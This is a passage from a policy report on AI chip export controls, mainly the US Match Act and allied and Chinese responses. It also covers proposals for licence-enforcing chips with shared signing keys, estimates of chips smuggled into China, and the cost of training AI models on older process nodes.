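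4. The Commerce Department then applies US controls to the tools of any ally that has not complied. It can claim authority over a tool with any American content at all, or act through American parts inside the tool.
5. If the ally later adopts equivalent rules, the department can lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

The House text exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would protect the Samsung and SK hynix plants there from the new countrywide ban. South Korea could even benefit, as VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* suggests that the two companies would gain over time if the act held back the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

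The Senate version gives officials 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. The House version has a longer deadline, which would matter to a parliament that had to change its export rules. The House text would also expire after five years, though ChinaTalk describes the act as nearly permanent and calls the two versions identical in substance. Hindustan Times reported in early December that allies would have eight months, which fits either the House deadline or the Senate's with its full extension.

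Servicing was the harshest part of the bill. The House text defines it to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. Zhang reports that the Senate version required US permission for such work at listed Chinese factories but told officials to refuse it, which would have amounted to a ban. The version agreed in December drops the ban, and companies will have to ask for permission, according to Eastland. How much this helps ASML depends on how BIS judges the requests, and little would change if officials refused them by default.

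The act has moved closer to becoming law at each stage of the annual defence bill. In July senators put it in a package of amendments, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include it in the final text. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for more than half a century, and the president must sign it. The administration has given technical advice on the act but has not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times.

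The loudest public objections have come from Europe. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise", and EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese state outlet had an interest in publicising the quarrel. Germany, whose companies make optics and lasers for ASML's machines, has also objected.

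European critics also see a double standard. According to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that Washington wants to stop European companies from selling machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. The complaint is weaker now than when Nvidia could sell its H200 to Chinese customers in return for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, and another bill in the same package would block exports of its better chips for at least 18 months.

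### What China can do to allies

Allied governments have recently seen what Chinese retaliation could look like. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its DUV rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, it did the same for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Several carmakers outside the United States had to suspend production, even though their governments had not imposed the tariffs.

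China went further in October 2025 with rules that were effectively its own version of the foreign direct product rule. They would have required a Chinese export licence for some products made in other countries if listed Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. A $100 million lithography machine could have needed a licence if it contained $100,000 of those materials. China also planned to review exports for making chips at 14 nm and below case by case. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year but left the April controls in place.

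The Dutch learned a similar lesson from Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over the company's main decisions, because it feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Court records showed that US officials had earlier told the Dutch that he would probably have to go for Nexperia to avoid American restrictions.

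China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda soon had to cut production in North America, and other carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China began allowing shipments again.

Japan is in a longer dispute with China. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to put thin films on chips (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*).

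None of Beijing's measures since 2025 was simply a punishment for allied chip controls. The dispute with Japan began when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might respond to an attack on Taiwan, and the rare earth controls were aimed mainly at the United States. The measures are therefore better evidence that Beijing can hurt a US ally than that it would do so over a particular rule. They still explain why a government might hesitate, because the harm fell largely on carmakers, which employ many more people than ASML and gain nothing from chip controls.

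On 7 April 2026, China's cabinet issued regulations that give the government further powers to take countermeasures when another country applies its laws abroad in a way that China considers unlawful. An ally that adopted controls by its own choice might still face retaliation, but a company that obeyed American law against its own government's wishes would have less protection from either side.

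### Persuasion and compulsion

Opponents of the Match Act argue that diplomacy has already worked. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan essay sympathetic to Trump, cites the EUV machine ASML was preparing to send to China during his first term. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of state Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse. This case was easy in one respect, because ASML had no existing EUV business in China to lose.

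The essay's other example supports compulsion at least as well. In 2023 BIS claimed authority over two older scanners made by the Dutch company ASML when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands then brought its own rules into line and took over the licensing in September 2024. The essay credits the flexibility of current law for this sequence, but the American licensing was itself a form of pressure, because the Dutch could recover control over their own exports by adopting similar rules. The fifth step of the House bill would repeat this bargain on a larger scale.

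Supporters of compulsion can also argue that long negotiations let Chinese companies learn what to stockpile. These companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, as they bought machines they feared they might soon lose access to. The Match Act's own deadline would also give them this warning, and the House text calls for steps by officials to prevent stockpiling.

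A threat to impose controls still has to be believable. If ASML disobeyed, the United States could fine it or cut it off from American parts, but cutting it off would also stop the machines that TSMC, Intel and Nvidia depend on. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum. The threat would probably work anyway, because ASML has a large American business and little wish to test the threat. It would work less well as a permanent arrangement, because a rule that applies to tools with any American content encourages foreign toolmakers to remove that content, and foreign chipmakers may look elsewhere for tools.

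Samsung and SK hynix have been testing Chinese tools in case Washington tightens its limits on exports and servicing, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). The Chinese machines cost 20–30% less than Western ones. If the Korean companies installed large numbers of them in their Chinese factories, those factories would depend less on American permission, and Chinese toolmakers would gain two of the world's most demanding customers.

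To persuade its allies, the United States would also have to address their fears. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China, and that many Europeans distrust Washington's attitude towards Moscow. The Netherlands might accept stricter controls more readily if the United States made firm commitments on Ukraine or helped with rare earth supplies, but export control officials cannot offer either by themselves.

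A deadline backed by a threat looks more reliable than open-ended talks if a pause has to begin within a year or two. The allies' own laws matter more for controls that must last, because those laws would survive a change of policy in Washington.

### Asking allies to put the switch in their own chips

All the controls discussed so far involve allies withholding something from China, whereas a mandate would put an off switch in chips that the allies themselves use. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to South Korea's government and companies. Under a mandate, South Korea would have to help enforce the operating licences and keep obtaining them for its own data centres. None of the four governments appears to have said publicly whether it would accept this.

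The domestic politics would therefore be different. Dutch or Korean voters hardly notice when their government refuses an export licence for a factory in Wuxi, but they would notice if a foreign authority could stop the computers at a hospital, a bank or a defence ministry. Legally, the Netherlands can set conditions on ASML's exports, but a requirement for every accelerator sold in Europe would probably have to come from the European Union, which makes most product rules for its single market.

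A mandate might be easier for allies to defend in one respect if it bound American data centres on the same terms. That would meet Groothuis's complaint about a double standard and make it harder for China to call the mandate an attack on Chinese industry. The United States would have to pass a domestic law first, because allies have little reason to accept limits on their computing power while American companies remain free to use theirs.

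The four governments would also want to know who could refuse the licences. If only an American agency signed them, the United States could threaten to withhold licences from every accelerator in a country during a dispute over trade or defence spending. The obvious concession is to share the signing authority. Britain accepted a similar arrangement during the Cold War for American Thor missiles on its territory, which could be launched only with keys held by a British officer and an American officer.

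What each ally gained would depend on how many signatures a licence needed. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each held one signing key and every licence needed all five signatures, any one government could stop every chip. Each ally would have a veto but would also be exposed to the vetoes of the other four. If a licence needed only three signatures, a pause would require three refusals, so no single government could shut down the rest. Allies would probably feel safer with the three-signature rule. But the United States would then need two partners to begin a pause, and three allies could license a chip over its objection, even a chip in Texas. Congress might find that harder to accept than the allies would find an American monopoly on licensing.

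The governments could require different numbers of signatories for different decisions. Two might be enough to suspend a chip that its owner had reported stolen, while a general pause could need three. The licensing software would have to distinguish between these cases, and safeguards would have to prevent anyone from using false theft reports to shut down a rival's data centre.

Taiwan would have unusual bargaining power because, in Petrie's 2025 design, the foundry prints the authority's public key into the chip. If Taiwan's government had no part in controlling the matching private key, it could forbid TSMC to print the public key. A refusal would achieve much less once millions of chips with that key were in use, so Taiwan would have to negotiate its share in the authority before production began.

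Taiwan's participation would complicate any later agreement with China, which rejects international bodies that treat Taiwan as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" in 2002, weeks after China joined. A licensing authority could use a similar title, but China would also have to decide whether to give Taiwan a say over Chinese computing power, which is much more sensitive than a vote on tariffs.

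## Chips outside the mandate: Chinese production, smuggling and the installed base

Even if every allied government agreed to a mandate, accelerators made in Chinese factories and those sold before the rule took effect would run without operating licences. A licence-enforcing chip stops working when its licence lapses, even if it has been smuggled to Shenzhen, so smuggling matters mainly for older chips. These have no licensing circuits, and governments do not know where the smuggled ones are.

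Forecasters compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power on paper.

### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is wider because each Ascend is much weaker than a new Nvidia chip. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% within Epoch's ranges.

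SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) had forecast that output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 as Huawei used up its foreign high-bandwidth memory, unless smuggling or Chinese production filled the gap. Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million would be similar, at 320,000, without two groups of chips. Half of the 1.5 million are a new model, the 950PR, which Epoch thinks uses a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 are older models built with the last of Huawei's memory stockpile and with memory smuggled in 2025.

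Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. This figure fits Epoch's estimate better, provided production speeds up in the second half.

Forecasters also disagree about how to measure a chip. Accelerators can work with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether it counted Blackwell's 8-bit or 4-bit speed. China's share would be about 2–5% of the US figure. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June, David Feith cited the same think tank's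 lower estimate of 1–2% for Huawei alone.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

Huawei is one of several Chinese producers. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that in the first half of 2026 Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market and Nvidia had 34%, or 678,000 chips. The rest would be roughly 770,000 chips from Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others, possibly including AMD. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but he gave no sales figures.

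SMIC, China's largest foundry, could probably make more processors than Huawei can currently use. Epoch's forecast includes about 1.07 million 950-series chips, each with two dies of around 400 mm². A standard wafer holds about 140 such dies. At the 40% yield that *Hindustan Times* gives for advanced Chinese chips, SMIC would need a little over 3,000 wafers a month to make them. Outside estimates of its capacity at 7 nm and below are in the tens of thousands of wafers a month, though phone processors and other companies' chips take up some of that. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Chinese accelerator output could therefore rise quickly if the memory shortage eased.

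Epoch does not expect China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory to ease soon. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output, or 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China greatly expands memory production and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

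James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes Beijing's draft plan for a national network of data centres that would use 80% Chinese chips. James thinks Chinese factories may not be able to meet the projected date of 2028.

Few of Huawei's Ascend chips leave China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei does not plan large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home, although it may supply limited quantities to countries with an urgent need. A mandate could change that, because buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia who disliked operating licences would have a new reason to want Ascends, and Beijing might decide that the diplomatic benefits justified exporting some.

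### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators discover,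 which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same period. This is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because the analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch also borrowed part of CNAS's method, so all three estimates could share the same mistakes.

Two cases account for most of the chips in Epoch's list of allegations. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, the servers went to a company that passed many of them on to China, where $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that one of the accused is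 a co-founder of Super Micro and that a House committee approved the chip security bill a week after the indictment. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation. According to Khaleej Times' *Jensen Huang back at Nvidia* (2026), US officials suspect the company of helping to smuggle chips into China, and Beijing calls the allegations a smear. Investigators have not publicly shown where the missing chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

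Grey-market sellers often deal in small quantities. One told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Such purchases are hard to trace, and the buyers could still use their chips together. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites, could let many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips do the work of one large cluster.

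### Chips already sold

Smuggled chips are a small part of the installed base, all the accelerators sold before a mandate. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a similar total of about 20 million sold since 2022, but both figures rely on Epoch's data.

The stock has grown a great deal since then. Nvidia alone should add 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If it still supplies about 60% of new computing power, the world will add around 38 million and finish the year with 60 million. Nearly two-thirds of the world's AI computing power would then be less than a year old. This growth would help a mandate, because new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. But it also means that each year without a mandate adds more chips without licensing circuits than the last.

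A firmware update could bring some of these chips under control, as Petrie proposed in 2024, but getting owners to install it would be hard. An owner who expected a pause could keep the old firmware, and a smuggler would. The government could legally require large data centres to install the update, or Nvidia could refuse to support chips without it. For custom chips, the government would have to rely on companies such as Google to update their own hardware.

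*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips and cannot disable them. Extending such software to older chips and adding a licence check would be new work. Owners with physical access to the hardware would also have plenty of time to look for flaws.

Scher and Thiergart suggest adding hardware instead, a second processor like the one in Aarne and Petrie's design. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Someone would then have to install it in millions of servers, so it makes most sense for the large data centres that hold most of the computing power.

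Tang and Tran report that American data centres are already retiring H200s. If their owners sell them, the chips will leave the buildings that inspectors know about, but a buyer could still use them. A mandate would need a register of second-hand sales, or an offer to buy and destroy old accelerators.

### How much a mandate would cover

The share of computing power that a mandate covers depends on three things: how fast the world's stock grows, how much new production escapes, and how long the mandate has been in force. Suppose the stock is multiplied by *g* each year, a share *s* of new computing power lacks licensing circuits, and no chips retire. After *n* years, the old chips make up *g*<sup>−*n*</sup> of the stock. The rest is new, and 1 − *s* of it is covered. The covered share is therefore:

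(1 − *s*)(1 − *g*<sup>−*n*</sup>)

If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year and 10% of new production falls outside the mandate, the mandate covers about 82% of the stock after two years (0.9 × (1 − 1/10.89)).

Current estimates suggest slower growth and less escape. If the stock went from 22 million to 60 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would grow about 2.7-fold. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028. If other companies keep pace, the stock would grow about 2.3-fold a year over 2027 and 2028. For *s*, 5% is close to the upper end of estimates for all Chinese production in 2026, and 1% is roughly what would escape if China had to rely on its own high-bandwidth memory. The last row of the table uses 12% to show what would happen if China did much better than expected.

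| Yearly growth of the stock | New production that escapes | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 10% | 63% | 82% | 87% | 89% |
| 2.7 times | 5% | 60% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| 2.3 times | 5% | 54% | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| 2.3 times | 1% | 56% | 80% | 91% | 95% |
| 2.3 times | 12% | 50% | 71% | 81% | 85% |

On current estimates, a mandate would take three or four years to cover 90% of the world's computing power, the smallest share that Buterin wants to be able to cut. If the first licence-enforcing accelerators went on sale in 2029, coverage would reach 90% in 2032 or 2033.

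The covered share approaches 1 − *s* over time but never reaches it, because the second bracket is always less than 1. If 10% or more of new production escapes, governments cannot achieve a 90% cut however long they wait, unless they also control some of the old chips. Buterin's upper figure of 99% would require *s* to stay below 1%, which is very unlikely without China.

China could pass the 10% limit by 2030, but only under favourable assumptions. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. If production outside China stopped growing after 2028, this would be 7–10% of the world total, and other Chinese designers could raise China's share further. If production elsewhere kept growing, as seems much more likely, China's share would be smaller. Smuggled memory would make little difference. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much memory as China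 could supply in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's and 6% of the world's.

Updating old chips would speed up coverage. If total computing power grew 2.3-fold a year, old chips would still make up 19% of it after two years. Even if 5% of new production escaped the mandate, governments could cover 90% of computing power at that point by bringing about 70% of the old chips under control. That looks achievable if the large cloud companies cooperate, since they own so much of the stock.

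A 90% cut would also be less drastic than it sounds. If the stock began at 60 million H100-equivalents and grew 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 730 million after three years. If 1% of new production escaped the mandate, a pause would leave 67 million running, more than when the mandate began. Better algorithms would by then let developers do much more with them. A mandate could undo the growth that followed it, but reducing the stock further would require control of the old chips.

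### Who could keep computing during a pause

China has far less computing power than the United States, but more of it would keep running during a pause. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies could use 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had earlier estimated 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8–4.8 million.

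A Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, this equals the capacity of about 2.6 million H100s. A reasonable estimate of the stock inside China is therefore 2.5 to 4 million H100 equivalents.

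Unlike the rest, most of the rented chips are in countries such as Malaysia, where new accelerators would have to contain licensing circuits that could stop them during a pause. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the computing power available to China for frontier training. A pause could therefore hurt Chinese AI companies badly even if Beijing never agreed to it.

Suppose China has 3.6 million of the world's 60 million H100-equivalents when a mandate begins. If the world's stock then grows 2.3-fold a year for three years and 1% of new production escapes the mandate, China would have about 10 million of the 67 million H100-equivalents that a pause could not stop, or 15%. If 5% escapes, China's share would be 40%. The rest would be chips made before the mandate and held elsewhere, mostly in the data centres of American cloud companies.

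American owners would thus keep most of the remaining computing power as long as they could use their old chips. But a pause would accomplish little if Microsoft and Google could still train models on those chips. If the United States and its allies shut them down too, nearly all the chips still running would be in China. No American president would want to begin a pause on those terms, and the military would have a strong argument for keeping a reserve of unlicensed chips.

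China would not immediately overtake the United States in a pause. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. Chinese developers have kept up partly by training on American models' output, and they would lose that help in a pause. But ten million H100-equivalents would still be enough for many large training runs, and China would probably take the lead if the pause lasted the one or two years that Buterin has in mind.

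### Bringing China in by agreement

Economic pressure or threats might persuade a small country to join, as Barnett suggests, but China is too large for that, so a long pause would need its consent. China would have some reason to agree. The United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China in October 2026, and a pause accepted by both countries would stop the Americans from using that advantage to pull further ahead. China would also give up less computing in absolute terms and might get better access to foreign chips in return.

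Beijing would also be giving up some control over its chip supply, which it values. Xu said Chinese people would not accept a future in which outsiders decide whether China can have certain products, ServerNews reports. Tang and Tran note that officials have reportedly made companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing foreign ones. Beijing would probably accept operating licences only if it had an equal say in granting them.

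Engineering should be a smaller obstacle than verification. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would need about 400 million transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million into each square millimetre, so the blocks would take up about 3.5 mm², less than 1% of a 400 mm² Huawei die. The United States would need to know that SMIC had put working blocks into every chip. Inspectors would have to visit SMIC's advanced factories and the plants that supply memory to Huawei, and China would expect the same access to American producers.

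Inspections could start before any chips that require operating licences exist. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. According to 24 часа, China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September, which would be an obvious place to start.

Large sites are also hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. The campus is one of the largest in China but has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

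Military data centres would be much harder. Barnett points out that each side must be able to prove it has no large hidden stock, and neither will want the other's inspectors in its most sensitive buildings. The two governments could agree on how many chips each could exempt, but each would still have to trust that the other's real number was no higher.

A Chinese company that owned smuggled chips would hesitate to declare them if it expected the United States to demand them back or punish the sellers it named. To get the chips declared, the United States might have to let such companies keep them in monitored data centres, which would reward the companies for breaking its export controls. For a pause, though, chips that these companies declare and keep are less dangerous than chips that nobody can find.

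## What training on older process nodes costs

A developer that refused operating licences could not buy new chips from TSMC, Samsung or Intel. It would have to rely on factories outside the mandate, at present mostly Chinese plants that make 7 nm chips without EUV machines. These chips can train the same models as newer ones, but the developer would need more of them and more electricity.

### Why smaller transistors save energy

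Chips compute by switching transistors on and off. Each switch uses energy roughly proportional to *CV*², where *C* is the capacitance of the transistor and its wiring and *V* is the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance. For decades engineers could also lower the voltage at every new node, a pattern known as Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it in 1974. If both *C* and *V* fell by 30%, the energy per switch fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third, of what it had been.

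This stopped in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows quickly as designers reduce the voltage, so voltages have fallen little since. Without a voltage cut, a 30% cut in capacitance saves only 30% of the energy. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* notes that American companies had built business models on the assumption that computing power would keep growing with tolerable energy use.

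*Defying Moore*, a study of AI chips on older nodes, compiles estimates of how the same circuit changes from node to node, with 12 nm set to 1:

| Process node | Power | Area | Wafer price | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 0.43 | 0.22 | 2.11 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 0.43 | 0.14 | 2.62 | 0.50 |

The assumption of no power saving at 3 nm may be too pessimistic, since TSMC advertised a saving of 25–30%. TSMC claims another 30% for its 2 nm node, but transistor density rises by only a little over 15%, according to SemiAnalysis. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that the energy used by the hardware that stores data on a chip has lately been falling more slowly. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost per transistor was roughly flat for years and is now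 rising at the newest nodes. A developer stuck at 7 nm therefore gives up density and energy efficiency, but loses little on the price of each transistor.

### The cost of one large training run

The number of chips a training run needs is:

chips = total operations ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. The cost is the price of the chips and their electricity.

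A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be 500 times the size that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. At 40% utilisation, finishing the run in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>), or about 146,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, they would use about 246 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 100 days.

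The table repeats this for two older Nvidia chips, using data-sheet speeds and power. For electricity, it counts only what the chips themselves use, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The H100 price of $31,000 comes from Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 chips. The other prices, $12,000 for an A100 and $10,000 for a V100, are roughly what those chips cost when new.

| | H100 | A100 | V100 |
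|---|---|---|---|
| **Process node** | 4 nm class | 7 nm | 12 nm |
| **Peak speed (trillion operations a second)** | 989.5 | 312 | 125 |
| **Power (watts)** | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| **Chips for a 100-day run** | 146,000 | 464,000 | 1.16 million |
| **Electricity** | 246 GWh | 445 GWh | 833 GWh |
| **Cost of electricity** | $20 million | $36 million | $67 million |
| **Cost of chips** | $4.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |

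Electricity is a tiny part of the bill, even with cooling and networking included. The chips would still be useful after the run. If they last three years and the run is charged only for the 100 days it uses them, chips and electricity together cost about $430 million with H100s, $540 million with A100s and $1.1 billion with V100s. Cloud companies have typically assumed a life of six years, which critics quoted by SpaceDaily consider too long. A longer life would make all three runs cheaper but barely change the ratios between them.

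These prices include Nvidia's large profits, which a state making its own chips would not pay. The three processors are almost the same size, so wafer prices give a rough idea of what their silicon would cost. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put a 5 nm wafer at $16,988, a 7 nm wafer at $9,346 and a 16/12 nm wafer at $3,984 (*Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*). At those prices, compared with the silicon for the H100s, the silicon for the A100s would cost about 1.7 times as much and the silicon for the V100s about 1.9 times as much. But an A100 carries as many stacks of high-bandwidth memory as an H100, so the A100 cluster would need more than three times as many stacks as the H100 cluster.

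Assuming 40% utilisation is reasonable but not cautious. Meta reported 38–43% for training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% on Nvidia's newer B300s, or 18% after counting time lost to restarts. At 18%, the H100 run would need about 325,000 chips. The comparison between nodes would still hold if utilisation fell equally on all of them.

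### How much of the gap comes from the node

The V100 run uses 3.4 times as much energy as the H100 run, but Nvidia changed the chip design as well as the node. By the estimates in *Defying Moore*, moving the same circuits from 12 nm to 5 nm, the H100's process family, would cut energy by a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for better design. Between the A100 and the H100, the node accounts for a factor of about 1.4 and design for about 1.3.

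The H100 can also do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 doesn't support, at twice its 16-bit speed. A developer that trained almost entirely in 8-bit numbers could nearly halve the H100's energy use, and the A100 would then need about 3.6 times as much energy for the same training. This advantage comes from the chip's design, so a 7 nm chip can have it too. Huawei's Ascend 950 series supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

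*Defying Moore* also estimates how much faster a new node makes a chip of the same size. It divides the chip's time into three shares: arithmetic, waiting for memory, and other delays. For language models it uses 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm could speed up the arithmetic 14.5 times, because more circuits fit on the chip and they switch faster. Memory would be no faster, since its speed does not depend on the processor's node. If the other delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, the overall gain is:

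1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is only a factor of 1.45. These figures probably understate the penalty for a large training run. The time shares come from BERT, an early, small language model, and modern training can spend more of its time on arithmetic. The calculation also gives the older chip the same memory as the newer one, which export controls try to prevent. The study's further claim that a specialised 12 nm chip could outperform an H100 is based on simulation.

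### CSET's tenfold estimate

Two 2020 CSET reports made the penalty look much larger. *Why AI Chips Matter* estimated that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times more cost-effective than older ones over three years. *AI Chips* attributed the penalty to older chips' energy use and concluded that developing cutting-edge AI without the best chips was "virtually impossible".

This estimate is of little use for judging China's position today, because CSET counted every chip at 16 nm or below as state of the art. The tenfold gap was between those chips, which included 7 nm accelerators, and much older ones. In *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, Buteau discusses another estimate, a 33-fold gap between leading and trailing nodes, and warns that it depends on the chosen design, utilisation and electricity price.

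CSET also used the cost of making a chip rather than its market price. According to eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report*, its hypothetical 5 nm chip cost $238 to manufacture, $108 to design and $80 to package and test, or $426 in all. A 700-watt chip running all year uses about $490 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, which is more than the cost of CSET's chip but less than 2% of the price of an H100. So energy efficiency mattered far more in CSET's calculation than it does to a company buying accelerators at today's prices.

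### Huawei's CloudMatrix

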